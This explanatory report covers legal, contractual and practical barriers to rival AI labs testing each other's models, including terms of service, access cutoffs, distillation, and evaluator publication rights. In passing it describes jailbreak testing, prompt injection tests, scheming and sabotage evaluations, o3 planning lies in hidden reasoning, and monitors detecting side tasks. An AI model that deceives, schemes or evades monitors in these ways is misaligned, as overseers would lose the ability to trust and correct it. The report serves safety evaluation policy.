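If rival labs tried to protect a joint project by promising not to hire each other's people, they could face antitrust suits. Large technology companies made similar agreements in the 2000s. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to approach one another's employees. The companies settled and accepted a ban on such agreements. About 64,000 employees then brought their own suit, arguing that the agreements had held down their pay. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel paid $415 million to settle it in 2015, after the judge rejected a smaller sum as too low.

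A general agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic not to hire each other's researchers would carry the same antitrust risk and cost those researchers a lot more. But the 2010 settlement allowed narrow promises that a genuine collaboration reasonably needs. Two labs could perhaps agree not to recruit the few people working on a joint test while it lasts. This would protect the project without affecting most researchers, though the labs' lawyers would still have to justify the agreement's scope.

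### Safety staff who left in 2026

TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* quotes an engineering executive who says safety researchers are among the people big technology companies recruit most aggressively. This is one person's observation, and the departures that drew the most attention in 2026 had little to do with pay.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and was not on a safety team. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Fortune (2026), he said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood the danger but felt locked in a race.

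Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety, Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reported. A lab can therefore attract researchers by taking safety seriously, and lose them if they stop believing that it does. Coxon found Anthropic's efforts sincere but concluded that no company could develop human-level AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He was hopeful about coordination, writing in a thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduced that warnings such as the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs to control their pace more feasible.

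Some colleagues agreed with much of this and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Digital Market Reports wrote in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

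If many people followed Bengio's advice, cooperation between labs could become easier or harder. Labs would lose the employees most likely to propose joint tests and argue for publishing the results. Neutral organisations such as METR could hire some of them and become better at testing every lab's models. A lab might also be more willing to give access to an outside evaluator who used to work for a rival than to the rival itself, but only if it trusted that person not to pass on what they learned.

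### The effect on joint testing

Recruiters already approach candidates through LinkedIn and professional networks, and they can find many researchers' names on published papers, so they hardly need joint projects to meet a rival's best people. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that it lost anyone because of their 2025 exchange.

That exchange is also some evidence against the idea that high pay prevents cooperation. The labs ran their tests just as Meta was making its largest offers, and OpenAI was raising pay that summer to keep people from leaving. But Meta took no part in the tests, so the exchange doesn't show whether a lab would work with a rival that was hiring away its staff.

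OpenAI and Anthropic have worried that embedded evaluators might carry information to competitors, which is the closest documented link between staff movement and safety access. This suggests that labs consider whether people might leak information when they negotiate access. They would probably have the same worry if researchers earned ordinary salaries, and no one has shown that labs became less willing to cooperate as pay rose.

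DeepMind's non-competes make some of its British researchers harder for rivals to hire quickly. If losing staff were the main obstacle to collaboration, DeepMind should have been among the labs most willing to test models with a competitor, but it did not take part in the 2025 exchange. This suggests that other obstacles matter more, though one lab is weak evidence, especially since Google also employs many AI researchers in California, where non-competes are generally unenforceable.

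## Terms of service that bar competing use

California law bars a lab from stopping its researchers from joining a rival, but a lab can still use contracts to limit what rivals do with its models. Most frontier labs' API terms of service include a competing-use clause, which forbids customers to use a model to build or train a rival product. The clause also applies to safety testers at other labs, because they are customers too. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, less than four weeks before the two companies published the results of their tests on each other's models.

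### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar customers from accessing its services "to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models, unless Anthropic expressly approves. The ban covers any work a customer does with Claude to build a rival product, even if none of Claude's answers end up in it.

OpenAI's Services Agreement for businesses is narrower. It bars customers from using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, but has no general ban on building competing products. It exempts models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as the customer doesn't distribute or sell them. This wording dates from May 2025. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026. But a US government reseller's copy of the agreement from May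 2026 has the same clause.

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid customers from using the services to develop competing models. Like OpenAI's clause, this one is about models, but it covers any use of the service, not just use of its output.

SpaceXAI, which calls itself SpaceXSI in its current contracts, has the broadest restrictions. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bars customers from using its models to develop, or help anyone develop, products that compete with the company "whether directly or indirectly". Its *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses also forbid training any AI system on the output, even one that doesn't compete, unless the customer's order form allows it.

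| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a rival product | Barred | Barred for AI models | Barred for AI models | Barred, even indirectly |
| Training on outputs | Barred if the model competes | Barred if the model competes, except private classifiers | Barred if the model competes | Barred for any AI system |
| Reverse engineering | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
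| Publishing benchmarks | No ban in the main contract | No ban in the main contract | No ban in the Gemini terms | Possibly barred as confidential |
| Exemption for safety research | None, but Anthropic can approve competing uses | None | None | Only for official testers or with written consent |

In May 2026, before xAI was renamed SpaceXAI, its *Terms of Service* (2026) expressly forbade customers to benchmark its services. The October version drops that ban but classes "performance information relating to the Services" as confidential. This might mean only speed and reliability, or it might include safety scores. Customers own the model's answers, so if safety scores are included, a tester could be free to publish every answer but not the score calculated from them.

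Meta and the Chinese lab DeepSeek have been more permissive about training on their models' outputs. Meta's licence for its downloadable Llama models used to bar developers from using the outputs to improve other language models. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, though anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need a separate licence from Meta, so the standard licence excludes some of Meta's largest rivals. The Llama licence doesn't cover Meta's newer Muse models.

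DeepSeek announced in January 2025 that customers could use its API's outputs for distillation. It released the weights of its R1 model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. A rival can test R1 on its own computers and publish the results without needing an account that DeepSeek could suspend.

### Why labs restrict competing use

Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives both safety and commercial reasons for the ban. The safety reasons are that a model trained on Claude's answers lacks the protections around Claude and that Anthropic can't monitor how anyone uses it. The commercial reason is that a customer who trains a competing model on those answers is using Anthropic's investment to undermine its business.

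Labs have a fair commercial reason for these terms, since they would have less incentive to spend billions of dollars on computing if a competitor could cheaply copy the result. Many ordinary software companies also forbid customers from using their products to build a substitute.

Safety explains only part of the rule. Anthropic lets customers train summarization and search tools on Claude's outputs, although these tools also lack Claude's protections. It prohibits using the outputs to train general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended writing, which could do more harm than a search tool but also compete with Claude. If safety were the only concern, the rule would probably depend on the new model's abilities and safeguards, and a careful competitor might get permission more easily than a careless one.

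Labs have a stronger safety argument for related rules that forbid customers from bypassing a model's safeguards. OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI have such rules in their terms, and Anthropic has one in its separate usage policy. If someone repeatedly tries to extract instructions for a nerve agent, the lab usually can't tell from the requests alone whether they come from a researcher or a terrorist. If it let everyone who claimed to be a researcher continue, attackers would claim that too.

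### Four projects under the clauses

The clauses are hard to apply to specific safety work. The table below applies them to four projects a rival lab might want to carry out. The verdicts are interpretations of the wording and assume the lab has no special permission.

| Project | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending safety tests to the rival's API | Allowed, except for attacks on safeguards | Allowed, except for attacks on safeguards | Allowed, except for attacks on safeguards | Unclear, and barred for attacks on safeguards |
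| Grading one's own model with the rival's | Unclear, but barred if the grades train the model | Unclear, but probably barred if the grades train the model | Unclear, but probably barred if the grades train the model | Probably barred |
| Training a small model on the rival's outputs to study inherited traits | Probably barred | Unclear | Unclear | Barred |
| Writing code for one's own model with the rival's assistant | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |

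*Sending safety tests.* Some safety tests are ordinary questions. In 2025, OpenAI asked Claude factual questions to see how often it made things up, which any customer could do. But OpenAI also tried to talk Claude out of its safety training, which would break the usual rules at all of these labs. SpaceXSI forbids "adversarial prompting" in general, which could include even a mild attempt to mislead the model.

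How a tester uses the results can also matter. Suppose a lab notices that Claude declines to answer when unsure, and then trains its own model to do the same. The lab has used Claude to improve a competing product, even though it copied none of Claude's answers. Anthropic is unlikely to complain, because it has said publicly that it allows benchmarking and safety evaluation, but its commercial terms contain no exemption for them.

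Testers also need to choose the right kind of account. On the free version of the Gemini API, Google uses customers' prompts to improve its products, and human reviewers may read them. A lab that tested Gemini this way could be giving Google its private test questions. Google doesn't use prompts from paying customers to improve its products, though it logs them for a limited time to detect violations.

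*Grading one's own model.* A lab might want another company's model as its automatic grader, since its own model may favor answers similar to those it would write. If OpenAI asked Claude to rate GPT's answers for flattery and published the average, it would be hard to call this product development. The label would fit better if OpenAI used the ratings to choose between two versions of GPT before launch. It would fit better still if OpenAI trained GPT to get higher ratings, and Anthropic lists using outputs as "training targets" among its prohibited uses.

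OpenAI's exception for private classifiers apparently lets a rival use OpenAI's outputs to train an in-house filter that separates harmful answers from harmless ones. It is unclear whether the rival could then use that filter to train its own chatbot, since OpenAI's outputs would be contributing indirectly to a competing model.

A researcher might train a small model on a larger model's answers to find out whether it picks up habits such as flattering users. Most studies of this kind would need a model designed for open-ended text generation, which Anthropic's help page rules out. The contract itself bars only competing models, and a small model used only in the laboratory hardly competes with Claude.

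OpenAI's agreement likewise bars only competing models, but a researcher can't safely assume that keeping a model private is enough to comply. The agreement's exception covers private classifiers but no other private models, and OpenAI wouldn't have needed that part of the exception if a private model could never compete. SpaceXAI's terms ban training of any kind, so they rule out private models too.

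Code written by an AI assistant counts as output, so a lab that uses it to build or train a competing model breaks all four sets of terms. The terms differ more on code for other parts of a product. An engineer who used Claude to write the billing page for a competing chatbot would be helping to build a competing product, which Anthropic forbids. OpenAI's clause probably wouldn't apply to that page, because it isn't an AI model.

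### Anthropic's withdrawal of OpenAI's access in 2025

Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude became public on 1 August 2025, just before OpenAI launched GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which summarized WIRED's reporting, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and systematically compared it with its own models. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing, and prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation.

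Anthropic's main public complaint was that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, before the launch. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty made the complaint to WIRED and called the use "a direct violation of our terms of service" (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*).

OpenAI replied that it was standard industry practice to evaluate other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety. Its chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, said the company respected the decision but found it disappointing, since OpenAI's API remained open to Anthropic, according to The American Bazaar.

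The two companies were therefore largely arguing about different activities. OpenAI defended comparing models, which Anthropic said it also accepted. Anthropic objected to the use of its coding assistant, and OpenAI didn't say in its statement whether its engineers had used it to write any of GPT-5's code. If they had, they broke the contract. But Crouse says the engineers used Claude Code to test GPT-5, and testing a model less obviously counts as building it. Neither company published enough detail to show whether the engineers broke the contract.

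Anthropic said it would still allow API access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. Crouse and The American Bazaar understood this as a promise to OpenAI, but The Decoder wrote that Anthropic hadn't clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify. The question seems to have remained open at the end of August, when Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic told Zeff that he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

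The labs published the results of their joint exercise despite the dispute. Zeff reported that the OpenAI team Anthropic had cut off was not the one that ran the tests, and OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to them. OpenAI didn't retaliate by closing its own API to Anthropic, which would have made further testing much harder.

Still, the case shows how hard it is to separate safety work from competition by looking at its purpose. Anthropic could see the prompts that OpenAI sent but not what OpenAI did with the answers. If OpenAI learned that Claude handled questions about self-harm better than GPT did, it could use the result to make ChatGPT safer, which would also make ChatGPT a better competitor to Claude. A lab that allows safety evaluation has to accept some competitive benefit to its rival, or trust the rival not to act on what it learns, which would defeat much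 of the purpose of testing.

### The disputes over Windsurf and Cursor

Labs also withdraw access when they see a competitor's ownership of a customer as a threat, even if no one has accused the customer of breaking a rule. In June 2025, Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company, which makes a coding tool. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder.

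OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and another coding company, Cognition, bought the rest. Cognition then announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again, The American Bazaar reported. The quick reversal suggests that OpenAI's possible ownership of Windsurf mattered more than the shortage of computing power.

The second dispute was between OpenAI and SpaceX, which bought Cursor, another coding tool, and renamed it Grok Build. Cursor's customers could use OpenAI's models through the tool. In August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX it meant to end this arrangement on 12 November because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. OpenAI later extended the deadline, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement, according to The Standard.

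The agreement has stronger protections for how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs, and OpenAI also improved its safeguards. In return, Grok Build gets more of OpenAI's models to choose from, including the more capable Astra. Neither company disclosed the financial terms or the exact wording of the protections.

This is useful evidence about mutual testing because the two companies had very little goodwill toward each other. SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, had recently lost a $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI. They still replaced a general ban with specific rules in about four months. But both had customers to lose, whereas a safety-testing agreement brings in no comparable revenue.

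A lab that wants to let a rival test its models can override its standard terms fairly easily. Anthropic can approve a competing use or sign an amendment with the customer. Under OpenAI's agreement, a signed order form takes priority over the standard text, and SpaceXSI can use an order form to permit training on its outputs. Two labs could use an amendment or order form to permit attacks on safeguards and to specify whether the tester may use the results to improve its own model and who decides what to publish.

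Labs that test each other's models would need to make that access hard to withdraw. Under its standard terms, Anthropic can end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can suspend a customer sooner if it reasonably believes the customer is using Claude to build a competitor. A lab that had just received an embarrassing result could use either power to stop the tests. A binding agreement, such as the one OpenAI and Anthropic drafted in early 2026, could rule that out.

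### Whether courts would enforce the clauses

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the most detailed legal study of these clauses, Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that many of them would survive in court. They noted that customers often broke AI companies' terms, but at the time no developer had gone beyond suspending accounts to seek damages or a court order.

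One argument against the enforceability of these terms rests on copyright. A licence normally permits someone to use something that the licensor owns and could otherwise forbid them to use. But American copyright law protects works by human authors, so most of a model's output probably has no copyright, and the same may be true of its weights. In that case a lab has little to license. It can still rely on its contract with the customer, but that contract doesn't bind someone who finds Claude's answers on a public website and never agreed to any terms.

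The labs' contracts make a copyright claim even harder. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI all assign to the customer whatever rights they have in the output, and Google promises not to claim ownership. The labs are therefore trying to control the use of output that they agree belongs to the customer.

A contract claim against the customer can also fail, because federal copyright law can override state contract law when a company uses a contract to give itself copyright-like rights that Congress didn't provide. Partly for this reason, a federal judge in California in 2024 dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had copied public posts from the site. Henderson and Lemley think clauses against competition are even more vulnerable than those against harmful uses, because courts have less reason to help a company keep out rivals.

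In *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), California's Supreme Court held that restraints between businesses are lawful if they are reasonable on balance, so the state's ban on non-competes for employees doesn't by itself void a clause barring competing use. A lab could defend such a clause by arguing that without it, the lab would have to restrict access to its models much more.

A lab that won in court might still recover little money because of its own contract. Under Anthropic's terms, neither side can recover lost profits from the other, and damages can't exceed the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A rival that had spent $1 million on Claude in that period would owe Anthropic at most $1 million, even if it had gained far more by breaking the competing-use clause. OpenAI's agreement has a similar cap but lifts it for wilful misconduct, and it allows claims for lost profits when a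 customer breaks the use restrictions. SpaceXSI sets no cap when a customer breaks its Acceptable Use Policy.

A public ruling on a clause barring competing use may take a long time, because Anthropic and OpenAI send most disputes to private arbitration. Both can still ask a court for an order to stop misuse. SpaceXAI's contract sends disputes to courts in Wichita County, Texas, so such a clause could first be tested in public there.

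The clauses can still harm a tester even if they are hard to enforce in court. Anthropic cut off OpenAI without going to court, and a lab can close an account in minutes. A large competitor could perhaps open another account through an intermediary, but it couldn't publish the resulting safety report without revealing what it had done. Weak enforceability therefore helps companies that copy a model in secret more than it helps those that test one openly.

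### Outside researchers and safe harbours

University researchers and non-profits also have to accept these terms, usually without lawyers to interpret them. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the November 2025 rules of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It found that the rules varied widely and were often both specific and vague, so researchers had to guess what a company meant. Companies also changed their terms at irregular intervals, so a project could break a rule that hadn't existed when it began.

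Anthropic's terms were the most extensive, addressing all 15 general categories in the comparison, while xAI's addressed seven. Only Anthropic and OpenAI specifically prohibited developing weapons. These rules are sensible for ordinary customers, but a researcher who wants to know whether a model would help someone build a weapon has to ask it for forbidden information. More detailed safety rules can therefore give safety researchers more ways to violate a lab's terms.

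Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that fear of losing an account or facing a lawsuit discouraged researchers from testing models and publishing what they found. They proposed a safe harbor to protect such research from penalties, and more than 350 people signed an open letter in support. Some labs offered special access programs, but a lab that chooses who gets access can favor friendly researchers.

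The proposal has a legal part, in which a lab promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows the rules for responsibly disclosing faults, and a technical part, in which it promises not to suspend the researchers' accounts. To keep attackers from abusing this protection, a lab could let universities or another independent body vet applicants in advance, or let researchers appeal suspensions through a fair process.

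Technical protection from account suspension is probably more important to researchers than legal protection from lawsuits. Lawsuits are rare, but automated misuse detection can suspend a researcher without anyone considering the purpose of the work. Technical protection is also harder to provide, because the lab has to recognize real researchers before its systems block them.

The biggest step since then has been the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their tests or published findings. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure. Anthropic,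 Google and OpenAI signed the full code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

This closely resembles what Longpre and colleagues asked for, with protection against both lawsuits and suspensions. But companies set the criteria for evaluators who apply for access, so the code doesn't necessarily protect a student who finds a fault while using an ordinary account. SpaceXSI's August 2026 policy still allows people to circumvent safeguards only if they belong to an official red team or have written consent.

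American law has changed less. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research into the trustworthiness of AI systems from the law against breaking digital locks. It concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from that law. An exemption would therefore have done little about suspended accounts. HackerOne, which runs programs that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a safe harbour template for AI research in January 2026, but each developer decides whether to adopt it.

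Labs have been more willing to pay for specific tests. In 2024 Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a new jailbreak that worked across many dangerous subjects, and OpenAI later ran a similar contest for biological risks. Participants have clear permission to test the models, but the lab chooses the subject and may require them to keep the results confidential.

A safe harbour for outside researchers would do little for mutual testing unless it also covered competitors. Longpre and colleagues intended theirs for public-interest research, and a lab could reasonably doubt that a rival's engineers were working only in the public interest. If the lab protected them anyway, it would want to limit what they could keep and reuse, and an independent academic might find those limits unacceptable.

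## What a tester could take away

A rival that tests a lab's model could train its own model on the answers it collects, or learn confidential methods. It could also put a warning in writing that is later used against the lab in court. A contract can forbid the rival from copying the model, but a lab that sues over a breach may recover little, so labs also limit what testers see.

### How distillation works

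To distill a model, a developer writes prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as fixing faulty code. It sends them to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to give the same answers to those prompts.

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt is *x* and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *yₙ*, the developer adjusts the student to make this sum as small as possible:

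loss = −[log *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *p*(*yₙ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₙ*₋₁)]

Each *p* is the probability that the student assigns to the token the teacher produced, given the prompt and the answer so far. If an answer has three tokens and the student gives each a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 2.08. If training raises each probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.32. After enough varied examples, the student also answers new questions of the same type much as the teacher would.

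Labs often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique widely used and legitimate. Anthropic objects when competitors use it to acquire another lab's abilities for a fraction of the time and cost.

Reasoning text is especially useful for distillation. If the teacher answers a math problem with just "42", the student has only one or two tokens to learn from, and they reveal nothing about the method. A worked solution might have 800 tokens that show the student how to divide up the problem, check a step and abandon an approach that isn't working.

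### How much data a test produces

In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese labs had used fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. The table compares these alleged campaigns with some safety research. Exchanges and conversations are different units, since one conversation can contain many exchanges.

| Activity | Purpose | Size |
|---|---|---|
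| OpenAI's jailbreak test, 2025 | Safety | About 1,200 attempts per model |
| OpenAI's scheming tasks, 2025 | Safety | 1,300 runs per model |
| Anthropic's main audit, 2025 | Safety | About 1,250 conversations, or 52,000 turns |
| DeepSeek's alleged campaign | Distillation | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Research on how models choose between principles | Safety | Over 300,000 scenarios |
| Moonshot AI's alleged campaign | Distillation | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
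| MiniMax's alleged campaign | Distillation | Over 13 million exchanges |

Anthropic said it had identified each lab with high confidence, but its announcement described the evidence without including the underlying records. Just Security reported that OpenAI made a similar accusation that month, telling a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs. Both accusers compete with DeepSeek. Fortune (2026) also asked where standard industry practice begins.

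If the figures are roughly right, ordinary safety tests produce far too little material to copy a frontier model's general abilities. Some tests are smaller than any in the table. For example, Anthropic used about 600 scenarios to check whether Claude Opus 4 would follow malicious instructions hidden in sources such as web pages and emails, according to notes on the model's documentation republished in বং-সময় সংবাদ's *ক্লড ওপাস 4 এবং ক্লড সনেট 4*.

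The content of safety tests also makes them less useful to a copier. Anthropic says the three campaigns concentrated on Claude's best skills, such as coding, using tools and completing long tasks. A safety tester mostly looks for failures, and a thousand conversations about blackmail would do little to improve a rival's coding assistant. But transcripts from a sabotage test such as SHADE-Arena also include ordinary work with tools, which a rival may want to copy.

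Query volume alone can't distinguish research from distillation either. The study of how models choose between principles used about twice as many scenarios as the number of exchanges DeepSeek allegedly made. A lab that cut off testers at 150,000 queries would block some useful research and still allow a small distillation campaign.

Pre-release access would increase the danger because the newest model is usually the most worth copying. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A rival with early access for testing could start collecting the model's answers before launch.

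### Hiding the reasoning text

The simplest way to protect reasoning text is to hide it or show only a summary. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model summarized the longest reasoning, in about 5% of cases, and users could read the rest in full. OpenAI kept its models' reasoning private, even from Anthropic's testers in 2025.

Hiding a model's reasoning does not fully protect it. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic has since built tools to detect such requests. A safety tester may have good reason to ask a model why it did something, so these tools could wrongly flag testers as distillers.

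In 2025 the policy deprived Anthropic of some of the best evidence about OpenAI's models, since o3 usually said so in its reasoning when it planned to lie. Anthropic's testers could see only what o3 then said or did. If a lie was convincing enough, they had no way to know that o3 had planned it.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes experiments that can measure this loss. One model worked on a software task and sometimes pursued a different task as well, while a second model tried to detect when it did so. METR compared how well the second model did this with and without the first model's reasoning text. Labs could use such results to decide which tests need the reasoning text and which work almost as well without it.

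Summaries of a model's reasoning are a poor compromise for testing. Testers often look for scheming in hard tasks with many steps, which tend to produce the longest reasoning, and a summary could easily omit the one sentence that reveals a deception. It might be better to let a few testers read the full text on the model owner's computers without copying it. People could read OpenAI's 1,300 scheming runs this way in a few weeks, but they couldn't check hundreds of thousands of conversations without an automatic grader.

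### Control over what evaluators publish

An embedded evaluator may also learn about training methods, failed experiments and future products, which customers cannot see through the API. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what such evaluators could publish, because they feared findings would reveal trade secrets. According to two people familiar with the talks, both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. In September, Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence".

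Both companies disputed parts of this account:

- Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them.
- OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

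These replies don't rule out much of what Reuters described. Anthropic confirmed that it would control what new evaluators published, and a company that decides what counts as confidential can remove a lot even if it doesn't approve the whole text. A Reuters source who knew about past dealings with the labs said that judging a model's risk sometimes requires information the lab considers crucial intellectual property.

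The talks moved quickly, at least at Anthropic. On 15 October the company said it could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic could require narrow redactions, which METR could publicly question without revealing what they covered. The company was developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, where SecureBio started, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. The third tier, which METR uses, adds access like an employee's.

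The precautions the labs discussed to prevent leaks to rivals would also make evaluations less useful. If employees watched the evaluators work, their colleagues might be less willing to criticize the company, and METR wanted private interviews for its assessments. Barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once would prevent them from comparing the labs directly, and it would not prevent leaks by someone who changed jobs a month later.

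The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in by two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, shows how a lab can influence a report without a veto. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing its feedback. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had affected their editing.

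### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows that an evaluator can get deep access and the public can still get little evidence. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

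In exchange for giving METR access, Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's report. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still describe its level of access, disclose that there were redactions and say whether its conclusions depended on them, as some did. The redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

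Anthropic said it was removing confidential data that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

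The safety reason is plausible, since a faster method that spread to every lab would leave everyone less time for safety research. But a company about to sell shares would probably have wanted most of the same cuts anyway. Readers can't tell which of the cut passages were dangerous to publish and which were only commercially valuable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) noted that the public has to trust METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

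Readers can at least see from a redaction that something is missing. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal evidence that it only summarized, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out. METR (2026) received the unredacted version of a different report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and discussed the redactions in the public version.

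Anthropic could show METR its most sensitive data because it could keep that data from competitors by editing the public report. If a rival such as OpenAI had done the assessment, it would have learned the secrets before the report was edited. Anthropic could have withheld the data from a rival, but then the rival couldn't have answered METR's question.

### A rival's warning as evidence in court

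Elon Musk has argued that liability would make mutual testing more effective. In July 2026 he proposed giving competitors a week or two of early access to new models, with the government acting only if a company was not working to fix a problem that a rival had flagged, Fortune reported. At the All-In Summit in September, he added that rivals should publicly warn of faults that a developer hadn't fixed. Ignoring such a warning could expose the developer to civil or criminal claims, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026). Ehsan quotes him as saying that if a lab released the model anyway, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Musk said his competitors had not accepted the proposal, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

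The legal argument depends mainly on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes use the Hand formula, under which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm times the size of the harm. Suppose delaying a model would cost a lab $10 million and an accident would cause $5 billion in damage. If the lab reasonably puts the chance of an accident at 0.1%, the expected harm is $5 million and it may launch on schedule. If a rival's tests show the chance is 1%, the expected harm is $50 million and launching on schedule looks negligent.

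These numbers are invented, and a real plaintiff would struggle to prove such probabilities. *Operational Agency* (2026) points out that written risk assessments can supply the estimates for the formula, replacing speculation with evidence that a plaintiff can obtain. A rival's report would probably persuade a jury even more than an internal one, because the lab could hardly claim that nobody had warned it.

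A company that fears this may prefer not to know. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes this problem in cyber insurance, where companies hide the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, so others can't learn from them. It argues that there is no reason to think AI will be different. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) similarly warns that where the law requires proof that a developer was reckless, developers may avoid asking what their models say or why.

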